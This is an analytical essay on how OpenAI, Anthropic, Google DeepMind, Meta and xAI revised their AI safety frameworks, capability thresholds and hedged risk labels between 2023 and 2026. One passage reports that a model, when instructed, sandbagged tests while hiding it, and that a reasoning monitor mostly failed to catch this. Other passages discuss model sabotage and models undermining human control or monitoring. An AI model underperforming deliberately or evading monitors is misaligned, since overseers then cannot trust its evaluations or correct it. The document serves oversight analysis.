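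OpenAI also departed somewhat from the 2025 version, which required it to halt further development until it had defined safeguards for Critical. It halted some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. This complies if the controls it announced on 7 August count as those safeguards. The framework sets out detailed security requirements only for High, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI wrote a full Critical standard in private or decided case by case what was enough for Astra.

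In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it promised to "evolve" the framework, and Constantin reported that a rewrite was under way. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. The Astra system card, which OpenAI was still revising in late September, uses the 2025 definitions. OpenAI has published what it did for Astra, but no rule for what it must do for the next Critical model.

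On balance, consequence drift occurred, mostly in April 2025, when a judgement about safeguards replaced the second score. Astra's release later made the change visible. The timing fits the prediction that rules change shortly before they would bind, at least for High. In June 2025, two months after the revision, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching High in biology, and it now treats Astra as High in that area. The fit is weaker for Critical, because 16 months passed between the revision and the first warning about Astra. The August delays are evidence of candour and suggest that the label still has some effect. The missing standard is the more serious problem, because OpenAI could give the next model the same label with weaker safeguards without breaking any published rule.

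### The rating that stayed below High

OpenAI's third area, AI self-improvement, is the only one in which Astra has not reached High. The company replaced its tests in this area when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol. Models had scored close to the maximum on one older test, and another included problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. The five new tests are closer to real research work and include speeding up the training of a small language model, improving another model after its initial training, and writing efficient code for OpenAI's own hardware.

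For the debugging test, OpenAI collected 41 real faults from its internal experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. According to the system card, this is better than Sol but below the indicative threshold for High. The text does not give the threshold, so it doesn't show whether Astra fell short by one fault or several.

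In the same card's appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI wrote that Astra's result on this test was below the *Critical* threshold. Both statements are true if the score is below High, and the second may be a slip. But someone who read only the appendix could reasonably think that Astra had reached High. Such slips matter more without the Low and Medium levels, because "below High" now covers everything from a model that is no use in research to one that just missed the threshold.

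OpenAI had less reason than usual to avoid a High rating in self-improvement. That rating requires only stronger security, which Astra already needs because of its other ratings. OpenAI will be under much more pressure to avoid a Critical rating, which requires a halt. The definition of Critical also became much harder to meet in 2025.

The rating might have been different under the 2023 definition of High, which covered models that could do open-ended, novel work on OpenAI's own AI code. Astra's score doesn't show whether it met that definition, because finding faults in experiments that people designed is not quite the same kind of work. An auditor who wanted to apply the 2023 definition to Astra would need tests of open-ended, novel work on that code.

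Any rating that depends on a low score also calls for caution, because a model can fail a test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly in some tests and to hide that it was doing so. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On a software-engineering test that OpenAI had once used to measure self-improvement, the monitor caught none of Astra's. These results do not suggest that Astra held back on the debugging test, where nobody told it to. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. This makes "below High" a less certain finding than "Critical", since a low score may be deliberate, while a model that breaks into a browser must be able to do so.

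## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic kept the names of its levels but changed the kind of thing they describe, much as OpenAI kept the word "Critical" but changed the rules around it.

### September 2023: levels for models

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the American scheme for laboratories that handle germs. That scheme runs from BSL-1, for germs that rarely make healthy people ill, to BSL-4, for viruses such as Ebola. In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an ASL described both a class of models and the precautions they needed, so an "ASL-3 model" had more dangerous abilities than an "ASL-2 model".

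Anthropic also promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level whose precautions were not ready. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that the policy made only a narrow exception for the behaviour of rivals. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

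### October 2024: the level becomes a set of safeguards

Version 2.0 of the policy, of 15 October 2024, moved the description of models' abilities into separate capability thresholds and kept "ASL" for safeguards alone. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company did this to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model. Biosafety levels similarly rate a laboratory's precautions, while a separate scale of "risk groups" rates the germs.

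The change gave "this model is ASL-3" a second meaning. In 2023 it meant that the model had dangerous abilities. From October 2024 it meant that Anthropic kept the model under ASL-3 safeguards, either because the model had crossed a threshold or because Anthropic could not show that it was far enough below one. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic commits to treating both cases alike and expects that its doubts about a model could last for some time.

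Describing a model as ASL-3 can be only partly true. Anthropic has one ASL-3 standard for deployment, which guards against misuse by customers, and another for security, which guards against theft. Some thresholds required only the security standard. If Anthropic moved a model from ASL-2 to ASL-3 without learning anything new about its abilities, the model would be better protected, but a reader who learned the scale in 2023 would think it had become more dangerous.

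Most of the other changes in version 2.0 loosened the policy. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running would have triggered ASL-3. Version 2.0 made that ability a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because Anthropic no longer believed that the ability, as first described, called for ASL-3. Anthropic also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is well below each threshold. The exception for rivals became much wider, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another company was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection.

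Some of these changes relaxed requirements that Anthropic disclosed it had missed. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and version 2.0 extended the limit to six months. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the required safety margin between current models and dangerous ones, and version 2.0 dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence. Both reasons are believable, and the lapses were small, but outsiders could catch a missed deadline or margin under the old rules, and the new rules gave them fewer such checks.

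### Spring 2025: new thresholds and the first use of ASL-3

Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold called CBRN-4, for models that substantially help state programmes to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research into AI R&D-4, for models able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

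Anthropic quantified "dramatically" as two years of average progress in one year. It estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024: a factor of 4.2 from more computing, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after training. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The estimate is rough, but it gave outsiders a specific figure to dispute.

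In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. It argued that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to define tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model, and it first applied ASL-3 less than eight weeks after the revision.

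Version 2.2, of 14 May, changed a footnote about employees who might steal a model. ASL-3 security previously had to protect against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy) or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore no longer required protection against the people best placed to steal the model, though it still covered employees without such access.

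Anthropic first activated ASL-3 eight days later, on 22 May, as a precaution for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could do so.

Anthropic called the footnote a minor revision and gave two reasons for it. The first was that the danger from weapons comes from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. This is the weaker reason, because a single stolen copy posted online would also give many people an unguarded model. The second reason, which is sound, was that the main danger in AI research is a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

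Whatever the merits of the change, Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before first having to meet it. Outsiders can't tell whether Opus 4's security would have failed the earlier version. If so, the policy would have required temporary measures of equal strength or, if that wasn't possible, tighter restrictions on the model.

### February 2026: arguments instead of levels

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that one company acting alone can't control the risk from AI. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

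Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore lists two sets of measures beside each threshold: those Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Instead of safety levels, the recommendations call for "a strong argument" from each developer, for instance that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may disagree about what makes an argument good.

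The thresholds no longer refer to ASL-4. In 2025, Anthropic expected a model that crossed CBRN-4 to need ASL-4 safeguards, and it required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, for AI R&D-5. It had never defined ASL-4 in detail. Security of roughly that strength is now only a recommendation, called SL4 after a level on a scale by the research institute RAND.

The new policy dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold too. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, while admitting that this was becoming hard to show. Crossing it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced misalignment risks to an acceptable level. The policy also left out nuclear and radiological weapons, and the ongoing assessment of cyber operations that version 2.2 had promised. Williams and Freund found no explanation for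 these removals in the policy. Less than six months later, OpenAI could not rule out its most severe cybersecurity rating for Astra.

In return, Anthropic set a threshold for models in a position to sabotage important work, began publishing risk reports, and started a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. It also made promises that depend on its rivals, so the policy still includes a conditional pause. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a "highly capable" model of its own, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that the catastrophic risk is contained.

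### What the levels still do

According to the appendix "Notes on ASLs", Anthropic still uses the levels to describe the safeguards on its existing models. It no longer uses them to specify safeguards for future models, because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

In practice, ASL-3 has become a minimum. Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which it summarises in a few lines as filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers" (which screen for dangerous content), controls on which users are exempt from the filters, continual searches for jailbreaks, and security controls. In Version 2.2, Anthropic had set out seven criteria for deployment and four for security, and had expected 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Readers now have to consult that older document to find what "ASL-3" originally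 required.

A more dangerous model also has no higher level to move to. If a model crosses the current threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Under the 2025 policy, a comparable model would probably have moved to ASL-4. This is compression, because "ASL-3" can now cover models both above and below a serious threshold. Readers need the capability codes in Anthropic's system cards, such as "CB-1", to tell these models apart. The codes give some of the information that the levels gave in 2023.

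### Four more versions by July

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), dated 2 April, reworded the threshold for AI research. Under Version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under Version 3.1, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects twice the progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the difference.

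The first route and the word "expect" make the threshold easier to meet. But the second route replaces a fixed historical period with Anthropic's estimate of what would have happened without AI, which outsiders can hardly check. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it noted "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

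Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. The Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, and it approves the reviewers.

Version 3.3, of 26 May, reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The February wording required a weapon capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new wording requires only comparable damage, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must also be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists through the whole job, from design to release. A model that significantly helped an expert team with one difficult stage might have met the February wording but would not meet the new one.

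Version 3.4, of 8 July, made the AI research threshold harder to meet by adding a second baseline. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without that help. If the expected rate were 10 points a year on some scale and the fastest observed rate were 12, the April wording would require 20 points a year and the July wording would require 24. Further acceleration must also now seem "likely" rather than just possible, as before.

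Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI's help only offset a slowdown from other causes, progress would be steady rather than runaway. The aim is reasonable, but Anthropic reworded the threshold when its models were close to it. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the models had already crossed it by 15 July, one week after the rewording.

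Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, despite the stricter wording. In an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November, it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only those pages could have missed the decision. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold. Both judgments can be true because the threshold can now apply to a company's pace of research without applying to any particular model.

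The clearest consequence drift in Anthropic's record concerns its threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. In 2025, a model that met this threshold would have required at least ASL-4 security, unless Anthropic used its exception for rivals. The present policy calls for ambitious security research, thorough logging of AI development, tests of the models' alignment and outside review of risk reports, but Anthropic does not commit to security strong enough to stop a state.

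### Counting the changes

The table classifies the main changes that affect the levels, the thresholds or how others can check them. A change is "tighter" if it makes a threshold easier to trigger, requires more of Anthropic or lets others check more, and "looser" if it does the opposite.

| Version | Tighter | Looser | Neutral or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New AI research threshold; new reports on capabilities and safeguards | Self-replication no longer triggers ASL-3; full tests every six months, not three; ASL-3 controls become general aims; ASL-2 security covers fewer attacks; lighter checks for trusted users; wider exception for rivals | ASL describes only safeguards; arguments replace fixed tests |
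| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | New sabotage threshold; risk reports; dated goals; promises to match safer rivals | No general promise to pause; ASL-4 dropped; AI R&D-4 dropped; nuclear, radiological and cyber risks dropped | Threshold for state programmes becomes one for new weapons |
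| 3.1, April 2026 | | Risk reports no longer need separate internal reviewers | AI research threshold reworded; freedom to pause made explicit |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside review and approves reviewers | | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | Fewer models trigger an update between risk reports | Threshold for new weapons reworded |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | AI research threshold harder to meet; fewer staff must get unredacted reports; reports may be up to 30 days out of date | Outside reviewers may divide a report between them |
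| **Total** | **9** | **17** | **8** |

The totals give a footnote the same weight as the end of ASL-4, and another coder would sort some changes differently. The list is also much coarser than Zhu's. But even if six of the changes counted as looser belonged in the last column, looser changes would still outnumber tighter ones by 11 to 9.

Over three years, Anthropic agreed to explain more about its decisions but loosened its limits on them. Five of the nine changes that tightened its commitments concern reporting or review, while thirteen of the seventeen that loosened them concern thresholds, tests, safeguards or the duty to pause.

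Several of the changes that loosened the policy also came shortly before they would have mattered, as the theory of incentives predicts. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements eight days before applying them, and dropped AI R&D-4 two weeks after admitting that it was becoming hard to rule out. Some of this could be chance, because Anthropic often revises its policy and releases models. The removal of AI R&D-4 is the stronger evidence, because it spared Anthropic from making the same difficult judgement about its next model.

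### Was the rewrite candid?

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind its rivals when the time came to pause. It could keep the promise and then use the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place.

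The rewrite may also have made Anthropic more honest about when thresholds are crossed. Under the old policy, declaring a threshold crossed could bring very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met a serious threshold before any current model had clearly done so, which fits this argument. Nobody can know whether it would have done the same if the announcement had required ASL-4 security.

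The case against the rewrite is that it removed fixed standards outsiders could use to judge Anthropic. Once Anthropic had defined ASL-4 security, an auditor could have checked whether the company had it. But whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic usually makes that judgment itself. Williams and Freund share this worry, describing the company as "grading its own homework". They add that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would provoke less reaction than a broken promise to pause. Zinner makes a similar criticism of the November declaration, that Anthropic has published its conclusion but not enough of its forecasts for readers to assess it.

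The Roadmap restores some fixed points of comparison. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and records that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October. Readers can compare the goal with the result, which they could never do with the undefined ASL-4. But Anthropic chooses the goals, judges whether it has met them and does not treat them as hard commitments.

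Events in late November supported both sides. On November 30, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The delay is six weeks, and the company may extend it in January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described such steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic was evidently still able to pause after dropping its general promise to do so. But no safety level required this pause, so the levels can't help outsiders judge whether it came late or should last longer.

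The argument from candour is the stronger one for the promise to pause, because the exception for rivals had already made that promise conditional. The argument is much weaker for some of the other removals. Anthropic's main argument, that acting alone would leave it behind, could justify dropping a pause or very expensive security. It does not justify dropping the affirmative case for AI R&D-4, since writing down why a model is safe enough would hardly let a rival overtake Anthropic. Risk reports include some of the same material, but Anthropic no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead.

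## Hedged and intermediate labels in safety documents

When a model is near a capability threshold, its developer often uses a label between "reached" and "not reached". OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology "precautionarily". Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. Several of Google DeepMind's Gemini models have crossed an "alert threshold" below a critical level.

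A developer that feared blame but did not want to make a full admission would choose hedged phrases, but so would an honest developer whose tests were inconclusive. Readers can't tell which from the wording alone, so it is more useful to check what the developer did next. The phrase worked as a warning if the developer applied the stricter safeguards and went on to settle the doubt, but it softened the label if it let the developer put off doing either.

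### OpenAI's precautionary High in biology

In one chapter of Astra's system card, OpenAI describes the model's biology rating with three degrees of confidence. It opens the chapter by stating that Astra reaches the High level. The biology section begins more cautiously, with OpenAI "treating" Astra as High. A few lines later, OpenAI concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and adds that further studies of people doing laboratory work may change this conclusion. Someone who read only the start of the chapter would think OpenAI had found that Astra reaches High, when it assigned the rating as a precaution. The safeguards are the same under all three wordings, so the hedge doesn't reduce protection.

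The High label in biology means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI's working assumption is that novices mainly lack practical laboratory know-how, so it tests its models for that know-how with four sets of questions, each with an indicative threshold, or pass mark.

| Test for High | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
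| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the tacit-knowledge test only because OpenAI counts refusals as successes. Astra's score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and OpenAI also counted 16 questions that the model had refused or not fully answered, for a total of 54. The pass mark is equivalent to 48, so if OpenAI had not counted those 16, Astra would have had to answer ten of them correctly to pass. It probably could have, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless the questions it refuses are also the hardest.

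Counting refusals this way is cautious because it makes a severe label more likely, but it also makes scores hard to compare over time. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so a developer can raise a model's adjusted score just by training it to refuse more. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in its scores mostly to safety training. An auditor who compared adjusted scores across models might wrongly conclude that dangerous knowledge had surged.

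SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that tested Astra before its release, instead excludes refused questions when calculating scores. On the 60-question test, that method would give 86%. On SecureBio's own tests, Astra set a record of 57.8% on one set of virology questions, roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on another test (65.9% against 66.5%) and did worse on a third (61.6% against 67.6%). On a longer task, rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. These results suggest a modest advance over Sol in biology, much smaller than the one in cybersecurity.

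### Where the pass marks come from

For three of the four High tests, OpenAI set the pass mark at the score that would beat about 80% of experts. On the virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%. The 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% as an estimate of the 80th. OpenAI tested 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. In a group of 12, only two or three people score above the 80th percentile, so a few different recruits could have moved the mark noticeably. The pass mark for the fourth test, on tacit knowledge, is 80%, the share of questions for which the experts' most common answer was right.

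Expert scores give a firm basis for comparison, and another organisation could repeat the exercise. But they measure whether a model knows more than experts, while the label concerns whether it can help a novice. A model might beat most experts on written questions and still be unable to get a beginner through the practical work, or it might help a beginner a great deal without matching the experts. "Precautionarily" is therefore a fair description of what three passes can establish. However, OpenAI gives no rule for how many passes are enough, so a reader can't tell whether a model with two would also be labelled High.

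The pass marks for Critical are based more on expert opinion than on expert performance. In the tests, a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. The table shows the better score where OpenAI tested two versions of Astra.

| Test for Critical | Pass mark | Astra's score | How OpenAI set the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging prediction | 0.600 | 0.528 | Advice from its own and outside experts |
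| Protein function (new) | 0.60 | 0.40 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts |
| Cell entry (new) | 0.75 | 0.45 | The same |
| Co-evolution (new; lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | The same, plus a statistical baseline |
| Protein binding (retired) | 30% | 0.0% | A survey of 20 experts and the judgment of its own specialists |
| DNA design (retired) | 90% | 11.27% | The same |

OpenAI calls the four current thresholds preliminary and admits that setting a threshold is difficult for each of the three new tests. Fourteen experts' opinions about what score would worry them can't establish that a model is dangerous at 0.60 and harmless at 0.55, because nobody has yet seen a model at either score do harm.

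Because Astra passed none of the four, OpenAI concluded that it "does not need to be treated as Critical". OpenAI did not hedge this conclusion, although the marks behind it are provisional and the company warns that its tests show only the minimum a model can do. It did hedge its finding that Astra is dangerous enough for High. Readers who rely on hedges to find the doubt would therefore miss the uncertainty about whether Astra falls short of Critical.

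### What a change of tests does to the label

OpenAI had good reasons for retiring the two older Critical tests. In the protein-binding test, some unfinished versions of the model inferred from the name of a computer setting that each problem had only one right answer. The DNA test scored a model's designs against another program's predictions, so a better model could score badly where those predictions were wrong. Astra's zero on the binding test is also suspect, because each problem offered five candidates and random guessing would be right about a fifth of the time. The score may reflect the test or Astra's answering strategy more than its ability.

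Replacing the tests did not change the rating, because Astra failed the old tests as well as the new ones. Readers can check this because OpenAI published Astra's scores on the old tests one last time. On the one test that OpenAI kept, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol scored 0.529, so there is no sign that OpenAI changed the tests to avoid an imminent Critical rating.

Retiring two of the High tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, could matter more. OpenAI is considering this because models may have reached the highest level these tests can measure. Astra passes both. Without them, it would have passed one of two tests instead of three of four, and a successor with identical scores might look borderline. Whether that successor stays High could then depend on how difficult the replacement tests are. Readers could detect the effect of that difficulty only if OpenAI also ran Astra on the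 new tests.

### How long a precaution can last

OpenAI first used a precautionary High label in biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online. It wrote then that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In September 2026 it still called the designation precautionary, although it had since run laboratory studies and Astra had far outscored most experts on two of the tests.

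Anthropic started from a similar position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model had a certain kind of ability. Its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the code CB-1, which means that the model does have that kind of ability.

The two companies test different models against slightly different definitions, so OpenAI need not reach the same answer. But once a precaution has lasted through more than a year of releases, readers can no longer infer from it that anyone is in active doubt. OpenAI can also lift a precaution when a new study looks reassuring, whereas if it had declared a model High, it would have to explain how it came to be wrong. Lifting the precaution may be justified if the study is good. OpenAI's hedge currently passes only half of the test, because the safeguards are in place but the question remains open.

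### "Cannot rule out"

The phrase "cannot rule out" describes the evidence and leaves open what the model can do. Suppose a developer's specialists think there is a one-in-ten chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The developer could truthfully write that it cannot rule this out, which sounds alarming, or that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, which sounds reassuring. It could still write "cannot rule out" if the chance were nine in ten, so readers learn very little from the phrase about how likely the danger is.

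The phrase can still be useful as a rule for action, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If doubt is enough to trigger stricter safeguards, poor tests lead to more protection instead of less. OpenAI used it this way in August 2026, when it halted some work on Astra because of doubt about the model's cybersecurity rating. This brought in safeguards before testing was finished. Within four weeks, OpenAI had completed the testing and replaced the hedge with a confirmed Critical rating.

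Anthropic's handling of AI R&D-4, its former threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, is a less reassuring example. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic would have had to make the same "affirmative case" on misalignment whether a model had crossed the threshold or Anthropic simply could not rule that out. When Anthropic determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, it said that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given a similar warning about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

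This wording stops just short of the phrase that would have triggered the duty. The admission was candid, and few companies volunteer that their safety judgments are getting weaker. Yet in 2025 Anthropic had stopped ruling out a danger from Opus 4 because test scores were rising, and in 2026 it resolved a comparable doubt in favour of the milder answer. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. The report gave readers much of the substance of an affirmative case, but without a binding requirement, and two weeks later Anthropic dropped the threshold.

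### Google DeepMind's alerts and levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, now formally covers the range below the top label on its scale. Its framework has two kinds of capability level, with an alert threshold slightly below each critical level.

| Label | What it indicates | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model may soon reach a critical level | Google assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
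| Tracked Capability Level | Without safeguards, a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm | Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before a general release |
| Critical Capability Level | Without safeguards, a heightened risk of severe harm | The same, supported by a safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable), and a recommended level of security |

Google's framework does not define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or a dollar amount, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm by both. The boundary between a tracked and a critical level for chemical and biological weapons therefore depends on how Google's staff interpret those words.

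An alert obliges Google to investigate, but not necessarily to add protection. Most response plans centre on new safeguards, but if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may instead move the alert threshold closer to that level. It may also move the threshold further away if rapid progress has made the margin too small. Either change can be sensible, but the framework openly permits evidence drift here, and an auditor would need to know each time the threshold moved.

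Gemini models have repeatedly crossed the cybersecurity alert threshold without reaching the critical level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records this result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which crossed the alert threshold for a level called Cyber Uplift 1. Gemini 3 Pro did the same in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' published documents, took the Gemini 3.1 Pro result as a sign of greater cyber ability than its predecessor's, but the result can't show an increase because the predecessor had crossed the same threshold.

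The second version of Google DeepMind's framework defined the alert as a sign that a model might reach a critical level "before the evaluations are run again". Three models in a row triggered it, but testers found each one below the critical level. These results don't make the alert wrong, since a safety margin is supposed to give early warnings. But readers learn less from a warning each time it recurs, as with the aviation alert that stayed at orange. The range between the alert and the critical level has become a broad category that separates few models from one another.

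Google's wording has changed with each version of the framework. The first version, of May 2024, had critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The second, of February 2025, added two for "instrumental reasoning", which concerned a model's ability to work against human control. A model would reach the first level when it had this ability at all, and the second when automated monitoring could no longer contain it. The third version, of September 2025, added harmful manipulation and treated misalignment as an exploratory topic. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had also narrowed its definitions so that the critical levels would identify the threats needing the strictest governance.

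Version 3.1, released in April 2026, introduced the tracked levels, which partly fill the gap left by this narrowing. It also let alert thresholds draw on expert opinion and other information as well as test results. The ability to work against human control returned as a tracked level, which covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". That phrase is now part of the definition, so doubt about such a model is enough to place it at this level.

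Google labeled this ability "Critical" in 2025 but now labels it only "Tracked", and the new version has no counterpart to the harder level, for models that monitoring can't contain. The labels alone suggest a softening, but Google now commits to periodic assessments of the risk from such models, including when only its own staff use them. This firmer duty probably matters more than the change in labels.

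Cybersecurity still has no tracked level, meaning an intermediate level with duties of its own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the tracked and critical levels separately for weapons and for loss of control, but assesses only the critical level for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is also the one area where several Gemini models are known to have crossed the alert threshold.

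Google DeepMind also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research with Argon, although AI was automating some parts of the work. The corresponding critical level requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The definition no longer gives a doubling as an example, so readers can't tell how far "no significant" acceleration is from "substantially accelerating", or whether a 30% speed-up would count as significant or substantial.

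Third-party summaries can also remove a hedge. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, reports that Google "commits to" a higher standard of security for misuse risks. But the framework calls that standard "recommended", and Google may proceed without it if Google judges its existing security adequate.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's scale runs from "moderate" through "high" to "critical". It has no "low", so a model Meta considers safe to release gets a label that other companies might use for a real concern. Since April 2026, Meta has also let safeguards lower a model's rating from "high" to "moderate", so "moderate" can now mean either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that it has the ability behind safeguards Meta trusts. Only the second kind of model becomes dangerous if someone defeats the safeguards. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety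 Claims*, counts Meta's Muse Spark among the recent releases with more explicit thresholds, scorecards and outside evaluations. Readers need that detail to tell which kind of "moderate" a model has received.

xAI avoids the problem of intermediate labels by having almost no labels. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, then assesses the model's abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, with methods and results for each. But without the capability thresholds that xAI dropped from its draft framework, Grok has no level to reach or narrowly miss. Readers get results without the developer's judgment of whether they add up to danger. They have fewer vague phrases to interpret, but also no commitment that a given result will trigger anything.

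### Anthropic's words for overall risk

Anthropic also rates the risk that remains after safeguards, and expresses each estimate in words. The table tracks its ratings for misalignment risk, which includes sabotage by a model.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's words |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| August 2026 | Risk Report on its deployed models | "low", raised from "very low" |
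| By early November 2026 | System card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

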